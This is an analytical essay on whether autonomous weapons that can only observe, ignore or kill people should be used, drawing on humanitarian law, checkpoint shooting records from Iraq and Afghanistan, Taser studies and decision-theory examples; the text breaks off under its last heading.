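# Autonomous weapons that can observe, ignore or kill but cannot detain

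## The three options, and the argument built on them

Autonomous weapons, once activated, select and attack targets without further human input. Navies have long used them against incoming missiles, and the landmine is a crude example. The war in Ukraine, with its many cheap armed drones, has made their use against people a practical question. Most of the dispute is about how well a machine chooses its targets, but a less familiar argument is about how few options the machine has. An armed drone can usually only keep watching a person it finds, leave the person alone, or kill. Soldiers and police officers can do much more, including detain people. The argument holds that this difference counts against autonomous weapons even when their aim and recognition software are excellent.

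Suppose a man walks towards a military position at dusk, carrying something over his shoulder that could be a rifle or a hoe. A patrol outside the position can shout at him to stop, and if he does not hear or understand, the soldiers can send up a flare or fire over his head. They can make him put the object down and step away from it. They can ask him where he lives, search him, keep whatever he was carrying, and hold him overnight until an interpreter arrives. If he raises a rifle, they can shoot him, and if he is wounded, they can bandage him and take him prisoner. A typical armed drone overhead can only keep filming him, fly away, or strike. A strike sometimes wounds instead of killing, but only by accident.

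The *option set* of a weapon, or of a person, is the list of things it can do to someone it has found. An *intermediate response* is anything on that list between ignoring and killing, such as warning, questioning, searching, disarming, wounding or detaining. Watching is not an intermediate response, because it does nothing to the person and gives them nothing to react to. Soldiers and police call it *escalation of force* when they go through intermediate responses in order before shooting to kill. Some steps use *less-lethal weapons*, such as pepper spray or rubber bullets, which are designed to stop a person without killing but sometimes kill.

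The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva body that promotes the laws of war, describes how an autonomous weapon comes to strike the man in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026). A person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure things like heat, shape, movement or speed, and it applies force when the readings match a pattern called a *target profile*. The user therefore does not know in advance whom or what the weapon will hit, or exactly when and where. This definition includes mines but excludes drones that only steer themselves or lock on to a target a human has already picked. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and find that the US Department of Defense, Human Rights Watch and many scholars use versions of it.

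A *remotely operated weapon*, by contrast, is an uncrewed weapon, such as the American Reaper drone, for which a human decides on every attack from a distance. It differs from an autonomous weapon in who makes the decision, or when, but over the road at dusk the two may have exactly the same options.

### The rules in play

Two bodies of law bear on whether anyone may kill the man, and they protect him very differently. The *law of armed conflict*, also called international humanitarian law, applies in war. On the usual reading, it lets a soldier kill an enemy fighter without asking whether that fighter threatens anyone at that moment. The *law-enforcement standard* comes from human-rights law and binds the police, and soldiers when they do police work. It allows lethal force only as a last resort against a threat to life, so a machine with no response between observing and killing will have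 difficulty meeting it. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written for the treaty talks in Geneva, likewise considers the use of anti-personnel autonomous weapons in policing likely to be incompatible with human-rights law. The question is harder in war, where the rules below decide it.

*Distinction* is the rule that attackers may aim only at fighters and military objects, never at civilians. A civilian who takes a direct part in the fighting loses this protection while he does so, so the man's status can depend on what he is doing as well as who he is. If he is a farmer with a hoe, any attack aimed at him is unlawful unless the attacker honestly and reasonably took him for a fighter.

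*Proportionality in attack* applies where bystanders are at risk. It forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military advantage the attacker expects. The rule does not weigh the death of the target. If the man is a fighter and the road is otherwise empty, there is no expected civilian harm to weigh, even if a patrol could easily have arrested him.

*Precautions* are the duties to verify targets and to choose means that spare civilians, as far as feasible. What is feasible depends on the attacker's capabilities, so a patrol can shout a challenge but a drone with no loudspeaker can't. The ICRC argues that because the commander of an autonomous weapon does not know which strikes it will make, the commander has to judge in advance whether every strike it could make would be lawful, over the whole area and for the whole time it is active.

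A fighter who is out of the fight through surrender, capture, wounds or unconsciousness is *hors de combat*, and the law protects him from attack. The law also prohibits *denial of quarter*, which means ordering that there be no survivors, threatening this, or fighting on that basis. Both rules assume that the attacker can notice when a person has stopped fighting. How a person can surrender to a drone is a separate problem. The ICRC finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons aimed at people would not put civilians and wounded or surrendering fighters at significant risk of unlawful attack.

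Meaningful human control is the demand that a human understand and decide enough about each use of force to be responsible for it. It is not yet a settled rule of law. *Enhanced Ethics for Military Users of Armed Drones* defends it by arguing that, if software selects and engages the targets, an unjust death might occur for which nobody could fairly be held responsible. *Meaningful human command* (2023) calls it a contentious standard for governing autonomous weapons, and argues for securing responsibility through instructions that commanders set down beforehand instead.

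### Five premises

With these terms the argument takes five steps.

1. Autonomous weapons of the kind now in prospect can only watch, ignore or kill the people they find.
2. Intermediate responses both reduce harm and reveal who someone is.
3. Without them, a weapon kills people it need not kill, or kills the wrong people.
4. Law or morality forbids such killing where the attacker can avoid it.
5. A human decision made before launch does not make up for the loss.

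The conclusion is that armed forces should not use such weapons against people, or should do so only under narrow conditions.

The first premise is a claim about hardware, and it does not follow from the standard definition of an autonomous weapon. Lundgren and Wood insist that their base definition cover both lethal and less-lethal weapons, so that nobody can settle the ethical debate by choice of words. Other writers include the limited options in their definitions. *Warfare* (2026), a reference entry on the subject, describes autonomous weapons as systems that may act independently in "kill–no–kill decisions". That fits an explosive drone, but it is a poor description of existing machines that carry a loudspeaker or pepper spray. If the premise is false of a weapon, the argument does not apply to that weapon, so an engineer may reasonably respond by designing weapons with more options.

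The second premise makes two separate claims, that the options between ignoring and killing reduce harm and that they provide information about the target. A shot in the leg does less harm than a shot in the chest, but the soldier learns almost nothing from it about whom he has hit. A question can provide that information but doesn't itself reduce harm. A challenge does both, because the farmer who drops his hoe has shown something about himself and given the patrol a reason not to shoot. Defenders of the three-option weapon will say that better cameras can supply the information. That may be true for some of it, but better cameras would not reduce the harm.

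The third premise covers two different victims, the civilian whom the weapon mistakes for a fighter and the real fighter who would have surrendered if asked. The premise also needs a comparison, since an artillery shell cannot arrest people either. The blog post *Theory of the drone 12* reports that the French philosopher Grégoire Chamayou compares the drone with the other means actually available for the same task. For the killing of Osama bin Laden in 2011, Chamayou argues, the alternative to a drone was a special-forces raid, not a carpet bombing. The post expresses some doubt about this example, because the raiders themselves relied on live video from a stealth drone and it is unclear whether capture was ever intended. Still, the method is right, because if no patrol could have approached the man on the road without being slaughtered, he was never going to be arrested.

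The strength of the fourth premise depends on who is killed. Hardly anyone defends the avoidable killing of civilians, and the duty of precautions already forbids much of it. Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker must spare an enemy fighter it could capture, though the law of armed conflict is ordinarily read as imposing no such duty. The argument therefore has strong legal support when it concerns civilians, but may have to rest on morality alone when it concerns fighters.

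The fifth premise answers the objection that it is enough for a human being to choose to launch the weapon and to set the area, the hours and the target profile, since gunners have always fired at places where they could not see the people. *Meaningful human command* develops this objection furthest, proposing "advance control directives", drawn up before deployment, to keep moral and legal responsibility with humans. Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026), in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules*, doubts that responsibility stays with them after launch. Once the enemy jams a drone's radio link, the only human inputs left are those made before launch, and nobody can verify afterwards what the drone detected or attacked. He thinks a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while the link is jammed is unlikely to face prosecution.

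Both sides of that exchange are about blame, which does not quite address the premise. A commander could accept full responsibility for the weapon and still have no way to shout at the man on the road. But a decision made in advance can keep him off the road. According to the ICRC, armed forces use most of today's autonomous weapons only where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out, and almost always with an operator watching who can intervene. In those settings, the version of the argument about farmers loses most of its force, although barriers do not help a fighter who wants to surrender. The milder conclusion, with its narrow conditions, is based on such settings.

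### Deciding badly, and having too little to decide between

People who object to autonomous weapons often treat two complaints as one. The first is that the machine judges badly, mistaking a hoe for a rifle or a child for a soldier. The second is that it has too few options. Improving its judgment would not give it more of them.

In an invented example, 100 men look exactly like the man on the road when seen from above in that light. Seventy carry rifles and 30 are farmers carrying tools. Even a weapon that judged these odds perfectly could not tell which kind of man it faced. Striking every time kills all 100, including the 30 farmers, while holding off every time lets 70 armed men reach the position. Better software working from the same picture would not remove that choice. If a shouted order to stop leads 27 of the farmers and 10 of the armed men to put down what they are carrying, attacking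 only the rest kills 60 armed men and 3 farmers. That spares 37 people who would have died if every man had been struck. This calculation overstates the benefit of shouting because it leaves out the armed men who use the warning to take cover or fire first. It also assumes that somebody comes to collect the ten armed men who gave up.

A remotely operated drone may have only the second fault. Its operator can be patient, well trained and legally advised, with hours of video to study, and may judge how likely the man is to be a fighter as well as anyone could, but the drone still cannot detain him. The argument therefore cannot be about autonomy alone. Its first four premises also apply to a remotely operated drone with the same options, and only the fifth is specific to weapons that keep selecting targets after the last human decision. Defenders of autonomous weapons can fairly ask why a critic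 who accepts remotely operated drones should reject autonomous weapons on these grounds.

They can also say that machines may cure the first fault better than people do. *The Problem with Killer Robots*, which Wood wrote alone, collects the case for this, much of it from the roboticist Ronald Arkin. Machines do not get angry or frightened. In a US Surgeon General's survey of troops deployed to Iraq, published in 2006, 4 per cent of soldiers and 7 per cent of marines admitted to having harmed non-combatants unnecessarily, and those with high levels of anger were twice as likely to behave unethically. A machine also has no life to protect, so it can move closer and wait longer before anyone has to decide. Observing is therefore the one option of the three that a machine may be able to use more fully than a soldier can. The extra time matters a great deal for the man at dusk. The patrol may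 have ten seconds to decide whether to trust him. A drone that its owner is willing to lose may have ten minutes, and in that time a man with a hoe will probably do something that a man with a rifle would not.

Wood accepts these claims and uses them against their proponents. If robots can aim better than any human and take risks that no human should, he argues, they have little need to kill. An army wins by imposing casualties, and a casualty is anyone who can no longer fight, dead or not. A robot as good as its promoters promise could aim for the legs. He compares a robot fighting insurgents whom a state treats as criminals to a police team raiding a mafia hideout, with orders to arrest the people inside if possible rather than shoot everyone who is armed. Designing such a machine to kill, he concludes, would therefore breach the ban on weapons that cause unnecessary suffering. Where killing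 is the only way, the robot can stop and ask a human.

Wood's argument is closely related to the five-premise argument, but it starts from a robot that has the option to wound, and he objects to designers who would leave that option unused. Most drones now in mass production carry explosives and have no such option, so his argument applies to them only as a demand to build something different. He opposes only lethal autonomous weapons, and he concedes that his objection from necessity would fail if they fought significantly better than non-lethal ones.

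### The drones near Bakhmut

The question may have gained its first real case in June 2026, when New Scientist reported that Ukrainian forces had tested fully autonomous drones on Russian soldiers two years earlier. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) dates the story, by Matthew Sparkes, to 10 June. Castellanos-Jankiewicz traces the incident to that story and to an Ars Technica article of the same month, which called it a one-time test. The source was Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker who spoke to New Scientist at a press event hosted by the Ukrainian embassy. In his account, relayed by Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026), ten quadcopters flew to the front with a "Terminator mode" switched on, searched for targets and attacked them. They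 had no radio link and sent back no video. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," he said. Drones with human pilots checked afterwards, and the count was "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

The evidence is thin for such a large claim. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) calls it, if true, the most concrete confirmation yet of a machine killing on its own decision. The German broadcaster ntv's *KI soll erstmals eigenständig Soldaten getötet haben* (2026) correctly presents it as a weapons producer's assertion. Many outlets have repeated the story, but their reports all trace back to one man who sells drones. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), Kyiv had not confirmed the test by August and was unlikely to, since Ukraine officially fields no such systems and prohibits the use of AI in the final stage of an attack.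 However, Tom's Hardware reports that officials at the same press event described talks with defence companies about loosening that rule. It would also be odd to invent an admission of conduct that one's own government forbids. The test probably took place, but its details are less certain.

If Kokhanovskyy described it accurately, the drones had fewer options than the three in the argument. "Everything it sees will be killed" leaves out ignoring people, and the drones observed people only to find them. The humans made their decision when they chose the area, so the outcome depended on who was in it. Nobody can now say whether either soldier tried to surrender or was already wounded, because the drones recorded nothing that anyone could see.

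The deaths of three civilians in Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026 are part of the same debate but support the argument much less. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), citing the New York Times, reports that a Russian drone with an experimental AI targeting system exploded near a petrol station. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that its operators had programmed it to destroy the propane tanks there, but it failed to clear a building and blew up beside people who were sheltering. The drone was not attacking those people, so the ability to warn or detain them would not have changed what it did. Under the ICRC definition, it may not have been an autonomous weapon if its operators had already chosen the tanks and the software only guided it to them.

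## What warnings, searches and arrests do that killing and ignoring cannot

Soldiers already rely on the second premise, that intermediate responses reduce harm and reveal who someone is. The U.S. Army's *ATP 3-07.6* (2015), a manual on protecting civilians, gives two purposes for escalation of force. One is to meet clear hostility, such as a crowd throwing stones, with as little force as necessary. The other is to find out whether someone is hostile, for example when a car approaches a checkpoint in an area where car bombs are a risk and does not respond to the first warnings.

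### From the road sign to the lethal shot

A checkpoint should start with signs in the local language, far enough out that drivers have time to slow down. Signs hurt nobody, and if a driver slows, the soldiers have some evidence that he isn't a threat, though one who doesn't may not have seen the sign. Human Rights Watch (2003) described an Iraqi who drove up to an American checkpoint in the dark, with no sign or light in view. He did not know he had to stop, and the soldiers killed him and three of his children.

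Soldiers next shout, sound a horn or raise a hand. In Stars and Stripes' *US seeks to reduce civilian deaths at Iraq checkpoints* (2006), Lieutenant General Peter Chiarelli, then the second-ranking American commander in Iraq, complained that most of these young soldiers could not speak Arabic. Light from a flare, lamp or laser carries further than a voice and needs no translation, but a dazzled driver still has to work out what it means. Soldiers can also point their weapons, steer a vehicle towards the car or block the road.

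A warning shot is the first of these steps that can easily kill. Bullets ricochet, and other soldiers nearby may take the noise for the start of a fight. The next step is the disabling shot, aimed at the tyres or the engine, which in theory harms only the car. Truthout's *Iraq*, which reports on a count the Bureau of Investigative Journalism made from leaked US military logs, includes a case from Ramadi on 14 June 2005. A car ignored the marines' hand signals, and they fired at its grille when it was about 100 metres away, a distance it would cover in five seconds at the 45 miles an hour they estimated. When it kept coming, they took the last step and fired at the driver. Seven of the eleven people inside died, two of them children. The log's author thought the shots at the grille had passed through the car near the floor, where the family had put the children.

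If the car stops at any point, the soldiers can question the driver, open the boot and hold anyone they are unsure about. A search gives much better information than a warning because it does not depend on how a nervous person reacts. Much of a warning's value is that it gets people to a place where soldiers can search them, so a weapon that can warn but can't search gets only part of that value.

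A police officer on foot usually starts within arm's reach of the person and able to talk, which is where those soldiers hope to end up. She can ask for a name and a reason for being there, check both, search for weapons and make an arrest. Officers use force when the person resists, which happens in roughly one US arrest in five. *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (Ba and Grogger, 2018) describes the Chicago Police Department's rules, under which the force an officer may use depends on how the person responds to each order. If he cooperates, officers may use only their presence and their voices. If he passively resists, they may use holds and techniques that cause pain. If he actively resists, they may use pepper spray, dogs and the Taser, which fires two wired darts and makes the muscles seize up. If he attacks, they may use punches and batons, but they may shoot him only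 if he is likely to cause serious injury or death.

The steps and their order vary. In the U.S. Navy's *Continuum Of Force*, written for armed guards, restraining and detaining come third, after presence and speech. At a vehicle checkpoint, soldiers cannot detain a driver until the car has stopped, and they may already have fired at it by then. The U.S. Army requires soldiers on law-enforcement duty to give an order to halt before they fire, and it prohibits them from firing warning shots. Its checkpoint doctrine allows warning shots when the rules of engagement do. So there is no agreed list of steps that a designer could build into a machine.

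### A third option, in numbers

An example with invented numbers shows how much a third option can matter. Let *p* be the chance that the man on the road at dusk is a fighter. Killing a civilian counts as a loss of 100, ignoring a fighter as 10, detaining anyone, fighter or not, as 3, and killing a fighter as 0. A commander might well count killing a fighter as no loss, though whether the law does is a separate question.

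| Response | Loss if he is a civilian | Loss if he is a fighter | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0 | 10 | 10*p* |
| Kill | 100 | 0 | 100(1 − *p*) |
| Detain | 3 | 3 | 3 |

If a weapon can only ignore or kill, killing has the lower expected loss when *p* is above 0.909. If it can also detain, detaining has the lowest expected loss when *p* is between 0.30 and 0.97. At *p* = 0.9, the expected losses are 9 for ignoring, 10 for killing and 3 for detaining, so a weapon that cannot detain has to choose between two options that are about equally bad.

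The result changes if a fighter's death counts as a loss. If that loss is 5, killing has an expected loss of at least 5 even when the man is certainly a fighter. Detention is then better at every value of *p*, so the case for capture no longer depends on doubt about who he is.

### What a shout is worth

In that calculation, detention only offers a milder outcome, but a warning can also change *p*. Suppose *p* is 0.5 before the warning, and 90 per cent of civilians stop when warned but only 30 per cent of fighters do. Out of 100 people, 45 civilians and 15 fighters stop, while 5 civilians and 35 fighters keep going. This makes *p* 0.25 (15 in 60) for those who stop and 0.875 (35 in 40) for those who keep going. If the warning is less clear and only 70 per cent of civilians stop, 15 civilians keep going instead of 5, and *p* for those who keep going falls to 0.70.

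Information is useful only when it changes what someone does. Soldiers who can detain people gain a little from the clearer warning, because they can let the people who stopped go and detain the others, which lowers the average loss from 3 to 2.7. A weapon that can shout but still only kill or ignore gains nothing in this case, because 0.875 is below its threshold of 0.909 for killing and it should ignore the man whether or not he stops. The shout helps such a weapon only if some of the fighters who stop also give up or go home, and the benefit then comes from that milder outcome rather than from the information.

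A warning can also lead a weapon to kill people it would otherwise ignore. Suppose 70 of the 100 people are fighters. Without a warning, a two-option weapon should ignore everyone, for a total loss of 700. If it shouts first, 49 fighters and 3 civilians keep going. Each of those 52 people has a 0.94 chance of being a fighter, so the weapon should kill them all. The total loss falls to 510, but three civilians die. If the designers expected 90 per cent of civilians to stop but only 70 per cent do, the weapon kills nine civilians and the total loss is 1,110, far more than the 700 from ignoring everyone. Detaining all 100 people would have given a total loss of 300.

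Adding a loudspeaker to a drone is not necessarily an improvement. The benefit depends on how well the designers know how innocent people react to warnings, and on what the drone can do with someone who doesn't react as expected.

### The right not to decide

Engineers met the same problem in machines that classify things such as printed characters. A machine that must label every smudged letter makes more mistakes than one that can set the worst ones aside. The computer scientist C. K. Chow worked out the best rule for doing so in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) states the rule for two classes. If the penalty is 1 for a mistake and *c* for rejecting a case, the machine should answer yes when the probability of yes is above 1 − *c*, answer no when it is below *c*, and otherwise reject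 the case. With *c* at 0.2, it answers only when that probability is above 0.8 or below 0.2.

Detention in the worked example is a reject option in which the two mistakes, ignoring a fighter and killing a civilian, carry different losses. Detaining has the lowest expected loss when the probability that the person is a fighter lies between two thresholds. The lower threshold is the loss from detaining divided by the loss from ignoring a fighter, or 3/10. The upper threshold is 1 minus the ratio of the loss from detaining to the loss from killing a civilian, or 1 − 3/100. If both mistakes carry the same loss, these are Chow's thresholds.

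The three-option drone can use watching as a reject option, putting off an uncertain decision for as long as time allows. It can also call a human operator, but that helps only if the operator has more information than the drone or can do more. A clerk who is sent a smudged character can identify it by reading the rest of the word, but an operator who is sent the same dark picture and can give only the same three orders faces the same choice as the drone.

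Chow's rule also assumes that the machine knows the probabilities, but *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) calls exact knowledge of them impossible in practice. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds*, which reports tests on remote-sensing images, Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimates contain errors, and a separate threshold for each class works better. Weapon designers could therefore set a stricter threshold for "fighter" than for "civilian". But somebody has to tune those thresholds on cases where the right answer is known, and often nobody ever finds out whether a person killed in war was a fighter.

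The example leaves out other things that matter as much as the probabilities. It measures all losses on one scale, so that letting eleven fighters go is worse than killing one civilian, and detaining 33 innocent people is slightly better than killing one. Few people think rights work like that, and the law doesn't treat them that way either. It forbids aiming at civilians at all and presumes that a person is a civilian when in doubt. The example also gives the soldiers unlimited time, whereas the marines in Ramadi had five seconds after their first shot.

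Its most doubtful number may be the expected loss of 3 for detention, because capturing people is dangerous. According to Chiarelli, a gunner near Fallujah fired on a vehicle heading for a control point in March 2006, and it turned out to be full of explosives. Anybody who had walked up to search it would probably have died. If the expected loss from detaining someone, including the risk to the captors, rises from 3 to more than about 9.1, detention is no longer the best choice at any value of *p*, and the two-option drone loses nothing by being unable to detain.

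### Checkpoints in Iraq and Afghanistan

The best-known case for improving the intermediate steps rests on US military figures that a spokesman gave to Reuters (Macdonald 2006). In 2005 American troops killed an average of seven Iraqi civilians a week in escalation-of-force incidents, mostly when soldiers at checkpoints or in convoys mistook civilians for suicide bombers. The average fell to four a week in January 2006 and one a week by June. In between, Chiarelli ordered senior commanders to investigate every serious casualty, and the army began to retrain soldiers, explain the procedures to Iraqis and hand out lasers to catch drivers' attention.

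The fall in deaths does not seem to have come mainly from fewer encounters. In early 2006 the military recorded about ten incidents a day, 5 per cent of which ended in a civilian's death, according to Stars and Stripes. In one week of June it recorded about 50 incidents, or seven a day, with a single injury. Incidents therefore dropped by perhaps a third, while deaths dropped by three quarters. This would fit with the milder steps having begun to work better, though a single week is limited evidence.

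Because this was not an experiment, nobody can separate the effect of the lasers from that of the investigations or changes in the war. The baseline is also weak, because the military only began to track these incidents in July 2005 and did not trust its early numbers. The leaked logs still support the general picture. The Bureau found nearly 300 civilian deaths of this kind in 2005, a little under six a week, and 320 between May 2006 and the end of 2009, fewer than two a week. The comparison can't show the value of having intermediate responses at all, because soldiers in 2005 could already shout, wave and fire warning shots, and the reforms improved these existing steps.

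The Bureau counted 13,963 incidents and 832 deaths from 2004 to 2009. At least 94 per cent of the incidents ended without anyone dying, which fits the claim that the steps reduce harm. The deaths fit the other claim, about information, much less well, because 681 of the dead were civilians and only 120 were insurgents. Channel 4 (2010), reporting on the same logs, adds 2,218 wounded civilians.

Drivers who had failed warning after warning were often innocent, partly because so few drivers were hostile to begin with. A senior intelligence source told Macdonald that there had been about 4,000 incidents in 2005 and that fewer than 2 per cent involved a real threat, although he could not confirm this. If 20 of 1,000 drivers are hostile and drivers react to warnings as in the worked example, 14 hostile drivers and 98 innocent ones keep going. Only one in eight of those who fail the warning means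 any harm. Among the insurgents and civilians whom soldiers actually killed, about one in seven were insurgents. The two shares are close partly by luck, since the reaction rates are invented, but where almost everybody is innocent, even a good warning leaves mostly innocent people among those who fail it.

Some drivers could not comply with soldiers' warnings. The logs include an elderly driver who met a US convoy in Ninewah province on 6 September 2008. He had cataracts and apparently did not see the soldiers shouting, waving and showing their weapons. He noticed the warning shots and tried to brake, as the soldiers wanted, but his brakes were bad and he lost control of the truck. The soldiers, who had followed the warning steps, then killed him. A 2019 study by Gregory, summarised in Peace Science Digest's *How Feelings Make Military Checkpoints Even More Dangerous for Civilians in Iraq*,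 drew on 154 declassified incident reports. It found that soldiers treated behaviour such as driving too fast near a checkpoint or swaying into the wrong lane as a sign of an attack.

Afghanistan is a less encouraging comparison. Oppel (2010), in *Tighter Rules Fail to Stem Deaths of Innocent Afghans at Checkpoints*, reported that American and NATO troops had killed 30 Afghans and wounded 80 from convoys and at checkpoints since the previous summer, and that none of the victims had proved to be a danger. General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the troops, had issued stricter rules to protect civilians, which seem to have reduced deaths from air attacks but not from these shootings. The United Nations, which also counted shootings by Afghan forces, recorded 41 civilian deaths of this kind in 2008 and 36 in 2009. A NATO spokesman said troops should expect that the person they were about to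 shoot was "confused rather than dangerous".

The Afghan figures cover only shootings that went wrong. They leave out drivers who saw the signal and stopped, so we can't use them to estimate how many people the warnings saved. But they show that failing to heed a warning is poor evidence of hostility when soldiers are frightened and drivers are confused.

Observation alone might sometimes have worked better. Chiarelli wanted gunners to count the people in a car, because suicide car bombers in Iraq almost always drove alone. The car in Ramadi had eleven people in it. Gunners could have applied his rule with a camera that watched for long enough, which supports the case for better sensors. The Army similarly recommends "tactical patience", meaning that soldiers should use distance and time to let a situation become clearer. But it combines this with warnings and barriers, because some behaviour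 stays ambiguous however long soldiers watch. It gives the example of a man digging at night, who may be burying a bomb or may be a farmer avoiding the heat of the day.

### Tasers and the gun that stays in use

Police forces have tested the claim about milder outcomes more directly by giving officers one additional weapon. Bleetman, Hepper and Sheridan (2022) explain in *The use of TASER devices in UK policing* that British police adopted the Taser in 2003 to fill the gap between irritant sprays and firearms. If people are killed because officers lack a middle option, adding one should reduce shootings.

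In Chicago it apparently did not. Before March 2010, only sergeants and training officers there carried Tasers. The department then issued about 400 to patrol officers. Ba and Grogger compared the change in patrol officers' use of force with the change among sergeants, who already carried Tasers. This difference-in-differences method removes any trend that affected both groups alike. Their data cover 36,112 incidents from 2005 to 2015, including 733 in which an officer used a firearm.

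At first, patrol officers mostly used the Taser in addition to other kinds of force, and their total use of force rose by just over 10 per cent, a result on the edge of statistical significance. Late in 2012 the department bought a new model and retrained its officers, with more material on health risks and their personal legal liability. After that, officers used the Taser in place of other kinds of force, both milder and harsher, and total force was an estimated 14 per cent or so lower than it would have been without the policy. Injuries to police fell. Injuries to civilians and the use of guns did not change significantly in either period.

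The estimated 14 per cent fall depends heavily on the comparison with sergeants. Patrol officers' reported rate barely changed, from 2.59 uses of force per 100 officers a month before the change to 2.63 after the retraining, while the sergeants' rate rose from 1.62 to 2.03. The fall is real only if patrol officers would have had a similar rise without Tasers. That assumption is reasonable, because the two groups' rates moved in parallel before 2010.

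The finding on guns is also uncertain, because police shootings are rare and the margin of error in the later period is wide enough to include a fall of more than half. Ba and Grogger (2019), in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Firearms*, again found that Taser use rose sharply and the use of firearms did not fall. But in a small training experiment that the two economists describe, officers with Tasers used their guns less. Of the 64 officers, 32 had Tasers as well as their usual weapons and 32 did not. When a role-player offered potentially lethal resistance, 17 officers without Tasers used their guns, compared with 7 of those who had them. Officers may have less choice in real encounters. An officer who believes that someone is about to shoot her is unlikely to reach for a Taser, which has a range of 30 feet and may miss.

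Whether Tasers reduce injuries depends partly on what counts as an injury. In one study that Ba and Grogger cite, 81 per cent of people hit by a Taser were injured if the small puncture wounds from the darts are counted, and 32 per cent if they are not. *Injury rates following conducted electrical weapons and other less-lethal force modalities*, a review of the literature, lists comparisons of injuries to suspects after agencies adopted Tasers. In most, the risk was between about a fifth and seven tenths of what it was without Tasers, but in one it was more than six times as high.

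Intermediate responses are milder than a bullet, but they differ so much from one another that "less-lethal" is a poor guide to what a given weapon will do to a person. *Less-Lethal Weapons and Civilian Injury in Police Use of Force Encounters* (Petersen, Koper and colleagues, 2024) analysed 2,348 incidents from 17 US police agencies, including hospital admissions, which are harder to dispute than small wounds. After adjusting for differences between the incidents, it estimated that chemical sprays put people in hospital or killed them in 4 per cent of cases, compared with 13 per cent for Tasers, 16 per cent for batons and projectiles, and 37 per cent for dogs. Only three people in the sample died, but *Human Health Risks of Conducted Electrical Weapon Exposure* refers to 163 cases, mostly in the United States, in which an autopsy named the Taser as a cause of death or a contributing factor.

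### When the milder weapon replaces doing nothing

The Chicago results also support the old complaint that people use less-lethal weapons where they would otherwise have used no force. Police researchers call this "lazy cop syndrome". Ba and Grogger explain it with a model in which an officer weighs the time an arrest will take, the risk of injury to herself and the suspect, and the chance of punishment. She may prefer a Taser to a gun because the consequences are less grave, and to talking because talking takes longer. The Taser would then replace guns in some cases and talking in others.

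Other police forces also saw increases. The Washington State Patrol recorded 269 uses of force in 2005, the year before it adopted Tasers, and 469 in 2007. Nobody has shown that the Tasers caused the rise, and crime or reporting may have changed. The Chicago data are weakest on whether Tasers replaced persuasion, because officers generally did not have to report encounters they settled with words or a light hold. If an officer used a Taser instead of spending ten minutes persuading someone, the records would show an additional incident. Still, the change after 2012 suggests that training and the threat of liability can limit the temptation to use a Taser instead of persuasion.

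The worked example shows the same effect. Adding detention replaces ignoring where *p* is between 0.30 and 0.909, and replaces killing only between 0.909 and 0.97. If people were spread evenly over all values of *p*, then out of every 1,000 people the soldiers would detain 609 whom they would otherwise have left alone, about 240 of them civilians, and 61 whom they would otherwise have killed, about four of them civilians. On those numbers, a careful drone that cannot detain mostly lets armed men go and kills few innocent people. The third premise, that such a weapon kills people it need not kill, therefore looks weaker than its supporters suppose.

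The proportions reverse when the user fears a missed attacker more than a dead civilian. If letting a car bomber through counts as 1,000 instead of 10, killing beats ignoring once *p* passes 0.09, and detention replaces killing ten times as often as it replaces ignoring. The gunners in Iraq were much nearer to this position, which helps explain why they fired on drivers of whom six in seven were innocent. A drone has no life to protect, but the soldiers it guards do, and they may set its threshold with a car bomb in mind. With that threshold, a weapon that could not stop and search anyone would kill many people whom a patrol would have checked and sent home.

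## Distinction: telling fighters from civilians without being able to challenge them

The third premise is that a weapon without intermediate responses kills people it need not kill, or the wrong people. How often it kills the wrong people depends on what its users do when they cannot tell who someone is. The law of armed conflict has a rule for such cases of doubt.

### The rule on doubt

Article 57(2)(a)(i) of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its targets are not civilians. If attackers are still unsure whether a person is a civilian, Article 50(1) requires them to treat the person as one.

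If everybody obeyed these rules, the inability to challenge people would lead to few civilian deaths. A drone that cannot question the man on the road at dusk leaves its user in doubt about him, so the user has to let him go. The disadvantage for armies would be that some fighters escaped. The third premise holds only if users ignore their doubts or the weapon attacks without registering any.

States disagree about how much doubt triggers the rule. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the rule applies only to substantial doubt that remains after an assessment, and that it does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. A commander who sends a drone instead of a patrol has fewer troops to protect, so on the British reading, less doubt should usually be enough to rule out an attack.

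The United States never ratified the Protocol. The Defense Department's *Law of War Manual* used to deny that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. The department reversed this in July 2023, and commanders must now presume that a person is protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates otherwise. The revision brings the American position close to the Protocol, but it doesn't specify how certain a commander must be, so a commander could read it as allowing an attack on fairly weak evidence.

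Civilians lose their protection from attack for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. The ICRC's 2009 guidance on direct participation sets three conditions. The act must be likely to harm one side's military operations or to harm people or objects the law protects, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side against the other. The guidance also treats members of an armed group whose continuous job is fighting as lawful targets at any time, much like soldiers. An attacker therefore needs to know either what a person is doing and for what purpose, or whether that person's continuous job is fighting.

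### A farmer, a fighter and a child

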